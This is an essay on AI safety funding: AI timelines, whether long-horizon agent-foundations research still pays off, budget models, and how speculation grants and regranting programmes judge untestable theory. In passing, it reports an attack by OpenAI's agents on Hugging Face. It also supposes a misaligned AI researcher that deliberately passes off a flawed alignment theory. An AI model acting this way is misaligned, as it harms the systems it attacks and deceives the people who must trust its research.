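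Most of the new money, however, depends on the same few share prices. Stan argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of AI companies therefore depends on the companies' own valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. That money probably came mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so her argument applies better to future funding than to this grant.

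The link to share prices is a particular problem for slow research. A stall in AI progress would give a ten-year theory project more time to become useful, but it would also reduce the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, and so the money available to fund the project. If progress speeds up, donors will have far more money, but the theorists may have too little time to use it. Money already in a donor-advised fund would avoid this problem only if the shares had been sold first.

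So far, there is clearer evidence that the new donors fund new subjects, such as digital minds and manipulation by chatbots, than that they fund longer-horizon research. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is the main documented exception. But agent foundations is such a small field that its funding could grow substantially without the typical donor becoming more patient. The OpenAI Foundation could match all nine agent-foundations grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round with less than 1.5% of what it was preparing to spend on resilience.

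## Whether slow research can still pay off if powerful AI is near

The AI Safety Fund and the OpenAI Foundation put urgent work first, while Jaan Tallinn keeps paying for agent foundations. Funders like these could agree completely about which research is good and still part over how much time is left to do it. The case for leaving slow research alone goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years.
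2. Research with a long payoff lag won't be ready by then.
3. Research that isn't ready by then will be worth little.
4. So donors should pay for research that will be ready soon.

All three premises are open to doubt. The last step is also too quick, because powerful AI could still arrive later even if it will probably arrive soon, and a donor who has already spent millions on fast work may get less from the next million.

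### How near is powerful AI?

Forecasts from 2026 differ by more than 20 years, partly because they concern different events.

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which received the largest grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Its forecasters try to predict when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think this will probably happen in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

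About 1,900 people have forecast on Metaculus when someone will announce the first "general AI system". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to tell it from a human, among other requirements. A separate question covers a "weakly general" system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked its panelists when most of them would agree that such a system exists.

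| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Middle half of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
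| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 |

Suppose an eight-year theory project starts now and would be usable in late 2034. The Metaculus forecast for general AI implies a 25% to 50% chance that the project finishes in time. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that their kind of AI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would exist by 2039. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so the project would have at least an 80% chance of finishing in time. The AI Futures forecasts imply that it would probably be too late. The first premise therefore depends heavily on which forecasters a donor trusts.

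The best new evidence for short timelines is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI assistance makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

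The estimate is fragile, though. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes forecasts that powerful AI is near, relying on data about how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that AI systems there complete much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. His critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, and METR looked only at Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

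Track records somewhat favour the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. The institute's panel shows the same pattern. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

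But the AI Futures forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Their best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating its own development in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75%.

Forecasts also change much faster than research does. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It had moved to June 2033 by that October and was back to November 2030 a year later. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 20% chance that even an *automated coder*, a weaker milestone than a superhuman researcher, would not arrive before 2035. By November, he and his colleagues all expected the superhuman researcher in 2027. A funder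 who had cancelled and restarted an eight-year project with each of these changes would have wasted a lot of money.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped distribute Tallinn's money in 2024 and 2025, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He sensibly argues that a plan that needs to run past 2027 is a bad one, but so is a plan that assumes everything will be decided that year and has no fallback.

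### Could AI finish the theory?

The second and third premises assume a fixed payoff lag, but eight years of human work might take far less time if AI does most of it. Vladimir Nesov made this case in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. He argued that future AIs doing research could still use a hopelessly incomplete agenda to decide what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what matters.

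Nesov thought this applied particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, because work on interpreting or controlling today's models could plausibly be useful soon anyway. He thought it held even for a donor who gave long timelines hardly any weight, and for research that people alone couldn't make practical for decades.

Suppose a theory needs eight years of human work, and after two years AI systems arrive that can do the remaining research ten times as fast. The remaining six years of work would then take about seven months. Had nobody started earlier, the AI systems would have needed just under ten months for the whole project, so the two years of human work saved only about two and a half months.

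Nesov's argument requires early human work to do more than save time. It is strongest if people are better than AI at the early stages of a project, such as deciding what a "goal" is or which question is worth asking, and AI is better at later stages, such as proving the theorem.

In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds up, AI can finish some very hard theoretical work once people have stated the problem precisely.

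Much of agent foundations lacks a precise problem statement. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether those assumptions describe the systems that companies build. An AI doing this research could produce hundreds of correct theorems about the wrong definition. One reader of Nesov's post concluded that a way to verify an approach would be among the most important things to have before handing research over to AI.

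Checking matters even more if the AI researcher might be misaligned. A flawed alignment theory could convince its readers, and a system with its own aims might prefer that they accept it. Another commenter, Haiku, thought this made the whole plan unsound, because it relies on help from the kind of system that people don't yet know how to trust. The problem is less serious for a weaker system that can do useful mathematics but couldn't plan such a deception, so it matters a lot which of these abilities AI develops first.

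AI assistance could speed up slow research, but it could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Suppose that at the current pace, powerful AI is four years away and a theory is eight years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, they are two and four years away, and the theory is still late. In this case, the theory is finished first only if AI speeds up theoretical work more than twice as much as it speeds up AI development.

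Current evidence on whether slow research can still pay off is discouraging but incomplete. METR measured faster progress in AI capabilities, but mostly on tasks with clear answers, which are rare in philosophical work on agency. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for alignment theory. The recent proofs suggest that its mathematical parts could speed up a great deal, but the search for good definitions may not.

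The theory might still catch up in the interval between useful AI researchers and dangerously powerful AI. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with a middle range from 8 months to almost ten years. An eight-year project would have to run about 3.4 times as fast as normal to fit into 28 months, and about 12 times as fast to fit into 8. (A weakly general AI might not be much of a researcher, in which case the usable interval is shorter.)

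### Who would direct the AI researchers?

Even if AI could finish a theory, someone would have to direct it to do so. Nikola Jurkovic, who also commented on Nesov's post, expected AI companies' leaders to decide what their AI systems research. They would probably never choose a theory they didn't respect. Jurkovic therefore wanted theorists to put more effort into building credibility and into explaining, in terms other researchers accept, how their work would make AI safer.

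John Wentworth, a theorist whom both Tallinn's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund have supported, disagreed. Companies sell access to models that are nearly as good as their best, so outsiders can use those models for research. He thought theorists should instead learn to work productively with AI.

The disagreement was about computing power and access to models. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep much more computing power for their own research once AI could do it, and that independent efforts couldn't compete. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research, and thought at least one company would keep selling access. Thane Ruthenis could imagine companies withdrawing public access because the models had become too dangerous or because using them privately had become more profitable. When progress is fast, even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with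 much weaker models.

Events since then support Ruthenis to some extent. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased and finished training between July and October 2026. A theorist outside the company would have been working with an older model. But that model may have been only a few months older, and Claude's part in the Riemann proof shows that at least one company is willing to spend computing power on pure mathematics.

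If Wentworth is right, theory grants should cover model access as well as salaries. If Jurkovic is right, some of the money should go towards clear writing, collaboration with companies and small demonstrations, which would also give other donors more to judge.

### What unfinished research is worth

In the earlier comparison, a donor with short timelines valued a theory project at $0.04V$ and a lie detector for language models at $0.08V$. That calculation treated any result that came after powerful AI as worthless. Suppose instead that a project keeps a fraction $f$ of its value if powerful AI arrives first. The theory project has a 20% chance of working and a 20% chance of being in time, so it is worth

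$$0.2 \times (0.2 + 0.8f) \times V.$$

At $f = 0.25$ this comes to $0.08V$, twice the original figure. The detector gains much less, rising to $0.085V$, because it would probably have been ready anyway. The theory project overtakes the detector when $f$ passes about 0.29.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. If we take that as $f = 0.1$, the theory project would be worth $0.056V$ and the detector $0.082V$. He pointed out that deep theory takes time away from work on current systems and policy, and worried that a mistaken theory could send future AI researchers in the wrong direction. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists naturally look for reasons their work still matters.

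That suspicion is fair, but it applies to experimentalists too, who have their own reasons for thinking that only experiments count. The value of $f$ probably varies a lot between projects. A theorist who proves after a year that a popular safety method can't work has produced something immediately usable. Early theoretical ideas are also usable if they suggest a good experiment, as Alexander Turner's did with steering vectors. Someone who has written 200 pages of definitions but hasn't yet proved a theorem may leave very little that anyone else can use. Funders could ask applicants what would remain if the project stopped halfway, which is easier to answer honestly than how long it will take.

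Slow projects also train people. Jurkovic expected a period when AI systems would be good at carrying out research but poor at managing it, and AI companies would want human experts to supervise many of these systems. Someone who had spent three years on a failed theory of agency might be good at noticing when an AI's theory had failed in the same way. On very short timelines, this mainly justifies supporting people who already know the field, because a new doctoral student would take too long to train. Jurkovic also warned that companies would be less likely to hire people who lacked recognised credentials or good relations with the company, and many independent theorists lack both.

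A pause in AI development would help long-horizon research more directly. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express adds that other leading AI companies supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

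The AI Futures forecasts leave out any large deliberate slowdown, so a donor who uses them has to estimate the chance of one separately. Suppose an eight-year project has a 10% chance of being ready in time without a pause and a 90% chance with a long one. If a long pause is 20% likely, the overall chance is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26.$$

A one-in-five chance of a pause therefore more than doubles the chance that the project is ready in time. A pause of only six months would barely raise it.

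### How much to spend on slow research

Even a donor who rejects all of these replies still has to divide a budget, and the second million spent on something usually achieves less than the first. A logarithm is a standard way to represent these diminishing returns. It adds the same value each time spending doubles, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $4 million to $8 million.

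Let $p$ be the chance that slow research matures in time, and suppose fast research always does. The total value is then

$$\ln(\text{fast}) + p \ln(\text{slow}).$$

If a share $s$ of the budget goes to slow research, the last dollar spent on fast research adds value in proportion to $1/(1-s)$, and the last dollar spent on slow research in proportion to $p/s$. The best division makes these equal, since otherwise the donor could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other. Solving for $s$ gives

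$$s = \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

For an invented budget of $10 million, the results are:

| Chance that slow research matures in time | Best share for slow research | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | $0.9M |
| 0.3 | 23% | $2.3M |
| 0.5 | 33% | $3.3M |

In this model, the donor with $p = 0.1$ does best by spending about $0.9 million on slow research and $9.1 million on fast research. If the donor spent only $0.1 million on slow research and $9.9 million on fast research, another dollar of slow research would be worth about ten times as much as another dollar of fast research, because there would be so little of it. Shorter timelines still matter a great deal, since a fall in $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the best budget for slow research by almost three-quarters.

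The formula can also be used to calculate $p$ from a donor's spending, because the ratio of slow to fast spending equals $p$ at the best division. In the Long-Term Future Fund's list of grants from 2023 and early 2024, conceptual research received $0.39 million and empirical research $2.21 million, a ratio of 0.18. That would be the right balance for a donor who thought conceptual work had an 18% chance of maturing in time. The fund's managers didn't choose grants this way, and they could fund only the people who applied.

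This result comes partly from the choice of a logarithm, which makes the first dollar of slow research infinitely valuable, so the best share is above zero however small $p$ is. If the model uses $\ln(1 + \text{slow}/2)$ instead of $\ln(\text{slow})$, measured in millions of dollars, the first dollar has finite value. With the same $10 million budget, the donor should then spend nothing on slow research if $p$ is 0.2 or less. At $p = 0.3$, the best amount is about $0.8 million, or 8% of the budget, instead of 23%. Money that other donors already spend on slow research lowers the best amount in the same way. Diminishing returns are a good reason to hesitate before cutting slow research to nothing, but they don't prove that every donor should fund some.

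The formula also assumes that a finished theory is no more valuable than a finished set of tests. If the theory were worth five times as much, the best share at $p = 0.1$ would rise from 9% to 33%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly recommends that donors weigh each possible arrival date for powerful AI by both its likelihood and how much good their money could do in that case. A donor who thinks little can help if powerful AI arrives next year could reasonably spend more on preparing for a later arrival than its probability alone would suggest.

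The formula's other omissions bias it both for and against slow research. It assigns no value to slow research that comes too late, which understates that research's value if $f$ is much above zero. It also assumes that fast research never becomes obsolete, which overstates the value of fast research, since tests of this year's models may be useless by 2034. Finally, it assumes that more money always buys more research. In agent foundations it may not, because the field consists largely of groups of one to three people, and training more researchers takes years. A donor who calculates that $3.3 million should go to slow research might find only enough available researchers to use $1 million.

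## Who should judge research that cannot yet be tested

A donor who has set aside $1 million for slow research still has to choose which researchers to fund. A theory of agency, unlike a benchmark, may take a decade to prove useful, and until then the donor has to rely on someone's judgment about which work is promising.

### Committees, peers and individuals

Suppose a mathematician proposes a new definition of what it means for an AI system to have a goal. Five people read the proposal. Four find it obscure, and the fifth thinks it is the best idea the field has had in years.

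A committee that needs broad agreement would turn down research that cannot yet be tested. Such committees tend to pass over work that only one member understands, and to fund work that all the members can follow but none is excited about. They are better at stopping a project with a serious flaw, because only one member has to notice the flaw and tell the others.

Academic peer review would probably find any mistake in the mathematics. But it can also let through irrelevant work, because a reviewer can confirm that a theorem is correct and new without knowing whether it will ever make AI safer. It is also hard to say who the peers are. Agent foundations is so small that many of its specialists know each other, while economists and computer scientists would naturally prefer questions that their own disciplines already recognise, so they can reject work that belongs to no established field.

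If the fifth reader had her own budget, she could fund the mathematician that afternoon. But the donor would be exposed to all her blind spots, and nobody would stop her if she mistook a confident manner for a deep idea or had a conflict of interest, such as being the mathematician's former flatmate.

Most funders mix these methods. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers voted but gave more weight to whoever was most excited about a grant, and the S-Process gives each Recommender a share of the money to allocate. Some programmes let one person approve a grant alone.

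### How speculation grants work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 *speculators*, chosen by Jaan Tallinn or the fund's advisers, direct some of Tallinn's money. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) reports that they had about $20 million to direct in early 2025, an average of $500,000 each, up from a total of $4 million at first. One speculator, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, told readers of his blog in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had $200,000 to give to charities "in any way I see fit". He hoped the post would also bring in applications that other speculators could fund.

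Eighteen speculators have let the fund publish their names. At least five of them (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so a theorist has a good chance of finding a reader who knows the subject.

The fund's general application also serves as a request for a speculation grant. A speculator can approve one within a week, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. A full S-Process round takes six to eight months.

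Speculators never handle the money themselves. Each budget is an entry in a spreadsheet, which rises or falls depending on what the next panel of Recommenders thinks of the speculator's grants. The fund calls this arrangement *impact futures*. In its example, a speculator named Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute, which leaves her with $150,000. After the next round, the software works out how much the Recommenders value that $50,000, measuring each dollar against the most valuable dollar Tallinn granted in the round. Suppose the answer is $33,000. Tallinn also decides how much to put back into all the speculators' budgets combined. If $v$ is the value of Alice's grant, $V$ the value of all the speculation grants in the round and $B$ the amount Tallinn puts back, she receives

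$$v \times \frac{B}{V}.$$

If $B$ is three times $V$, Alice gets $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. At that rate, her budget grows whenever the panel thinks her grant was more than a third as valuable per dollar as the best spending in the round.

Alice may also be a Recommender, as at least five speculators were in 2025. In that case the software ignores her scores when it values her own grants. (This wouldn't stop two friends on the panel from being generous to each other's.)

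Impact futures give speculators a reason to be careful, but they don't solve the problem of judging slow research, because they settle within months based on the opinions of a panel that can't test the theory either. A speculator's best strategy is therefore to predict the panel. Panels also change their minds. In the second half of 2023, the Topos Institute had a $70,000 speculation grant, and the Recommenders then thought it should get $4,000. In 2025 it had a $30,000 speculation grant, and the Recommenders thought it should get $220,000. Topos may have had different plans or less money from elsewhere by then. But a speculator who backed it both times, with the same faith in its mathematics, would probably have lost budget the first time and gained it the second.

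The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95% of the applications Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. That share, which is not the speculators' approval rate, is high because Recommenders can ignore applications without a grant, although a Recommender occasionally adds such an application personally. The speculators therefore control entry to the round, and they can admit applicants until two weeks after the deadline. A theorist usually needs one enthusiast among the speculators to reach the panel and another on the panel to get more money.

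### Speculators and theorists in 2025

The table shows the nine agent-foundations grants from the 2025 round. The fund deducts any speculation grant from the final recommendation, so Eisenstat, for example, was due another $573,000 after the round. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and Payor were due nothing more because their speculation grants were larger than their final recommendations.

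| Recipient | Speculation grant | Final recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 |
| John Wentworth | $200,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $130,000 | $230,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| Live Theory | $30,000 | $128,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $20,000 | $593,000 |
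| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | $20,000 | $165,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | none | $79,000 |
| **Total** | **$895,000** | **$1,880,000** |

The speculation grants equal 48% of the final recommendations. The figure for the whole round is 22%, based on amounts published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Individuals seem to have been keener on theory than the panel was.

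But many speculation grants were probably made mainly to get an applicant into the round. Of the 82 recipients that had a speculation grant, 43 had one of $40,000 or less. SecureBio's was $20,000, and the panel then recommended $754,000. The small first grant isn't evidence that the speculators thought poorly of SecureBio, since $20,000 was enough to get it into the round. Eisenstat's $20,000 may have served the same purpose, in which case his much larger final grant doesn't show that the panel saw something the speculators had missed. A total that combines such grants with ones meant to cover a year's salary is hard to interpret.

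A $200,000 speculation grant would cover most of a lone theorist's budget but only a small part of a large organisation's, so it is fairer to compare the theorists with other recipients whose final recommendation was $300,000 or less. This limit excludes Eisenstat. The last column below also ignores any part of a speculation grant that exceeded the final recommendation.

| Recipients | Speculation grants as a share of recommendations | Ignoring any excess |
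|---|---|---|
| All nine agent-foundations grants | 48% | 39% |
| Whole round | 22% | 21% |
| Eight agent-foundations grants of $300,000 or less | 68% | 56% |
| The other 42 grants of $300,000 or less | 42% | 36% |

The theorists still lead by 20 to 26 percentage points, so size explains only part of the difference. The rest depends on a few people. Without the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, the 68% would fall to 53%. Speculators may also have given theorists more because the theorists had fewer other funders and couldn't wait six months for a salary.

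The institute is the clearest case of individuals committing more money than a panel. The previous year's panel had recommended $53,000 for it. One or more speculators then promised more than four times as much. The 2025 panel could have matched that but recommended $85,000. It will probably be years before anyone knows who was right.

### The Future Fund's regrantors

*Regranting* works in a similar way, but usually without a later panel. A funder gives individuals a budget and they recommend grants at their own discretion. The Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the largest trial in this field. In 2022 it set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial. About 20 regrantors started in February, and by April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars.

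The regrantors had to find the projects and judge their quality. Staff mainly checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and usually replied within 72 hours. The fund also judged grants by a later opinion, paying regrantors partly according to whether it went on to support the projects they had started.

By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, including $11 million for AI, according to the Future Fund (2022). Eleven large grants made up about three-quarters of the total. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

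The fund's early assessment of regranting was favourable. The fund wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as its open call. However, the staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, even without deferring much to the regrantors. On that estimate, only about $6 million depended on trusting a regrantor's judgement over the staff's. The regrantors had shown they could find good projects, but this is weak evidence of whether they could recognise a good theory the staff would have rejected.

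The clearest theory grant in the fund's published examples was $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for research on alignment theory. He applied through the open call rather than through a regrantor. Thomas Kwa, who later did theoretical work for the Long-Term Future Fund, received $37,500 through a regrantor for unspecified AI safety research.

The fund intended to review the grants more systematically in October. FTX collapsed in November, and no such review seems to have appeared.

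### Lightspeed Grants

Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the speculation grants, launched Lightspeed Grants in 2023 with money mainly from Tallinn. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), he complained that applicants could wait months for an answer while donors played "donor-chicken", each holding back to see whether another would pay first. He promised most applicants a decision within 60 days. Applicants in a hurry could ask for one within 14 days, and he used the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators for those requests.

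About five evaluators, whom Habryka and the donors chose for their general reasoning and their networks, drew curves for the value of each project. The software first worked out what each evaluator would fund alone. If four of them had each given the same $1,000 to an organisation, the organisation received $1,000 in total and each evaluator got $750 back. Evaluators could spend the returned money on their less common choices, so this is another way to let one believer fund an unpopular project.

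The budget grew from $5 million to almost $10 million. The agent-foundations grants counted earlier for late 2023 were 4.6% of the combined round but 9% of Lightspeed's own money, or 12% including the Hebbar grant.

Orthogonal, the largest of these recipients, also had a speculation grant of $275,000. Under the rules for combining the two programmes, the grant replaced Lightspeed's second instalment but not its first, which was $438,000. Orthogonal was therefore due $713,000 in total, although Lightspeed's evaluators had recommended only $493,000, according to figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

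Lightspeed never ran a second round. In the forum thread *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Habryka blamed a shortage of operating money and a lawsuit from FTX. He had paid five evaluators $20,000 each, and the round took about eight months of staff time. He thought running it again would cost roughly $500,000 a year. Donors were apparently more willing to pay for grants than for someone to choose them, even though that sum was only about 5% of the money Lightspeed distributed. No retrospective of the grants seems to have appeared.

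### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a website for charitable funding, has given its regrantors much smaller budgets than the Future Fund did. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. Manifund (2025) reports that it raised at least $2.25 million for the 2025 programme and gave each regrantor $100,000 or more. Those regrantors had made 146 grants worth $2.0 million by June 2026, an average of less than $14,000 each.

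Judging by their titles, five projects in that programme were mainly conceptual. They received about $150,000, or 7.5% of the money. The largest, with $80,000, was on *acausal* interactions, in which agents that can't communicate or affect each other still take each other's likely decisions into account. Another $40,000 went to a project called *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. Including the $25,000 given to Principles of Intelligence would raise the share to almost 9%.

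Thomas Larsen, a former Long-Term Future Fund manager, gave more than half of the $150,000. He works at the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters have some of the shortest timelines in the field, so short timelines evidently don't stop everyone from funding theory. Larsen said that the acausal team included some of the clearest thinkers on the subject, and that several people he trusted had spoken well of them. Habryka had similarly relied on references when he judged Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics. A person given their own budget still has to trust other people's judgment, but can choose whom to ask.

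Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, was the programme's biggest recipient, with $365,000. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher who mostly runs experiments, gave $100,000 of this because Forethought's work had led him and his collaborators to new areas of research. Nobody can yet test Forethought's larger claims, but funders can partly judge its work by whether experimentalists use its ideas. This approach would also work for some agent foundations research, though it would favour theorists whose ideas soon suggest experiments.

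Manifund's assessments of its own results are encouraging but weak. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal for donations, describes successes such as Apollo Research. Manifund's regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 in 2023, but Manifund acknowledges that Apollo already had $2 million from other funders. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson, who had just joined Manifund's staff, picks out three grants he particularly liked and calls his judgements low-confidence. A stronger assessment would score every grant from 2023, including the unsuccessful ones.

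His best example for theory is Timaeus, which got its first funding from four regrantors in late 2023. He thinks their $143,200 brought its research forward by months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since supported Timaeus several times, which is good evidence that the regrantors spotted a group other funders would like, but only indirect evidence that its mathematics will make AI safer. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* also says that three regrantors' published reasons helped Timaeus when it applied to larger funders. If those reasons were mistaken, they may have misled the larger funders.

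### Friends funding friends

Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus, had mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland. A critic could call this favouritism, while a supporter could answer that Hubinger had watched Hoogland do research, which is better evidence than an application form, especially when the theory is too new to test.

This use of local knowledge is one of the main arguments for delegation, along with speed. When Future Fund staff launched their regranting programme, they told prospective regrantors that a diverse network would help them, and let them fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. One reader, a small donor, said that a ban on funding acquaintances would have blocked several of his most promising grants. In agent foundations, such a ban would exclude many of the people best able to judge the work.

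Applicants unknown to the grantmakers are at a disadvantage. A talented mathematician in Nairobi who has never met a regrantor may write an excellent proposal and still lose to someone's former student. Aaronson's public invitation was one way to reach such people, and the fund's open application form is another. Neither guarantees that a busy speculator will read a stranger's proposal as carefully as one from someone they know.

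Disclosure works best when outsiders can see who made each grant. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name and usually a reason, and some of the reasons mention conflicts of interest. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000, for example, she noted that her employer was working with Lightcone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list doesn't name the speculator behind each grant, and the Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private.

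Several small programmes can also depend on the same person. Habryka ran Lightspeed, was a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and is a speculator. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, receives Wentworth's and Lorell's grants on their behalf. None of this is improper, and the 2025 list doesn't show whether he approved either speculation grant. But his opinion may have helped or hurt a theorist at several programmes, so one he rated poorly may have had fewer independent chances of funding than the number of programmes suggests.

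### Backing what others have rejected

A small funder may mostly see applicants whom larger funders have already turned down. Because of this *adverse selection*, projects still looking for money may be worse on average than projects overall. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had this in mind when he gave $60,000 through Manifund to a fellowship for bloggers. He thought funders had overlooked the fellowship, so its lack of money wasn't a bad sign. Larsen and Mangla went further and treated Lightcone's difficulty in getting money from the usual funders as a reason to give.

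How much a funder should worry that others have rejected a proposal depends on how well those funders could judge it. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good, and a large funder accepts 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 6 good proposals and 64 bad ones, so the next funder has a 9% chance of picking a good one at random. If the proposals are for theory that nobody can yet test, the large funder might accept only 30% of the good ones and the same 20% of the bad ones. That would leave 14 good proposals and 64 bad ones, and the next funder's chance would be 18%, close to the 20% before any were accepted.

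So the harder a theory is to judge, the weaker a rejection is as evidence about its quality. But the large funder may have rejected the applicant for a reason it can judge well, such as a dishonest reference or a previous grant that produced nothing. A regrantor who learns of the rejection should find out the reason before deciding that the other funder lacked vision.

### When one approval is enough

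Adverse selection can arise with only two funders. Another problem, which philosophers call the *unilateralist's curse*, grows with the number of people who can act alone. If 40 speculators read a bad proposal and any one of them can approve it, the decision rests with whoever overestimates it most.

The table shows how likely a project is to get a speculation grant if each of the 40 reads it and decides independently. The percentages in the first column are invented.

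| Chance that each speculator approves | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70% | 34% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% |

Requiring a second approval would work well if good projects appeal to 10% of speculators and bad ones to 3%, because it would halve the bad projects' chances and barely hurt the good ones. But a strange but correct theory might also appeal to only 3% at first. The rule would then halve that theory's chances too, and speculators would lose much of their advantage over a committee.

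Who should judge depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do. If a theory of agency is wrong, the donor usually loses a year or two of someone's salary, so there is a good case for letting one believer decide. But if a project could spread dangerous biological knowledge, make AI systems more capable or do harm in some other way, one person's optimism puts everyone at risk. The Future Fund's process reflected this difference, since staff left quality mostly to the regrantors but could block a grant that looked harmful. Its staff admitted that this caution may also have made them miss some worthwhile grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects speculators to tell each other about their decisions, which gives a worried colleague a chance to object, although the published rules don't mention a veto.

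The table's figures also assume that the speculators think independently. Five of the 18 whose names are public have worked at the same institute, and they may like or dislike the same theories for the same reasons. If so, a second approval from the same group adds much less than the table suggests, and a theorist whose ideas the group dislikes may have far fewer than 40 chances.

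## What the 2023 shortfall did to speculative grants

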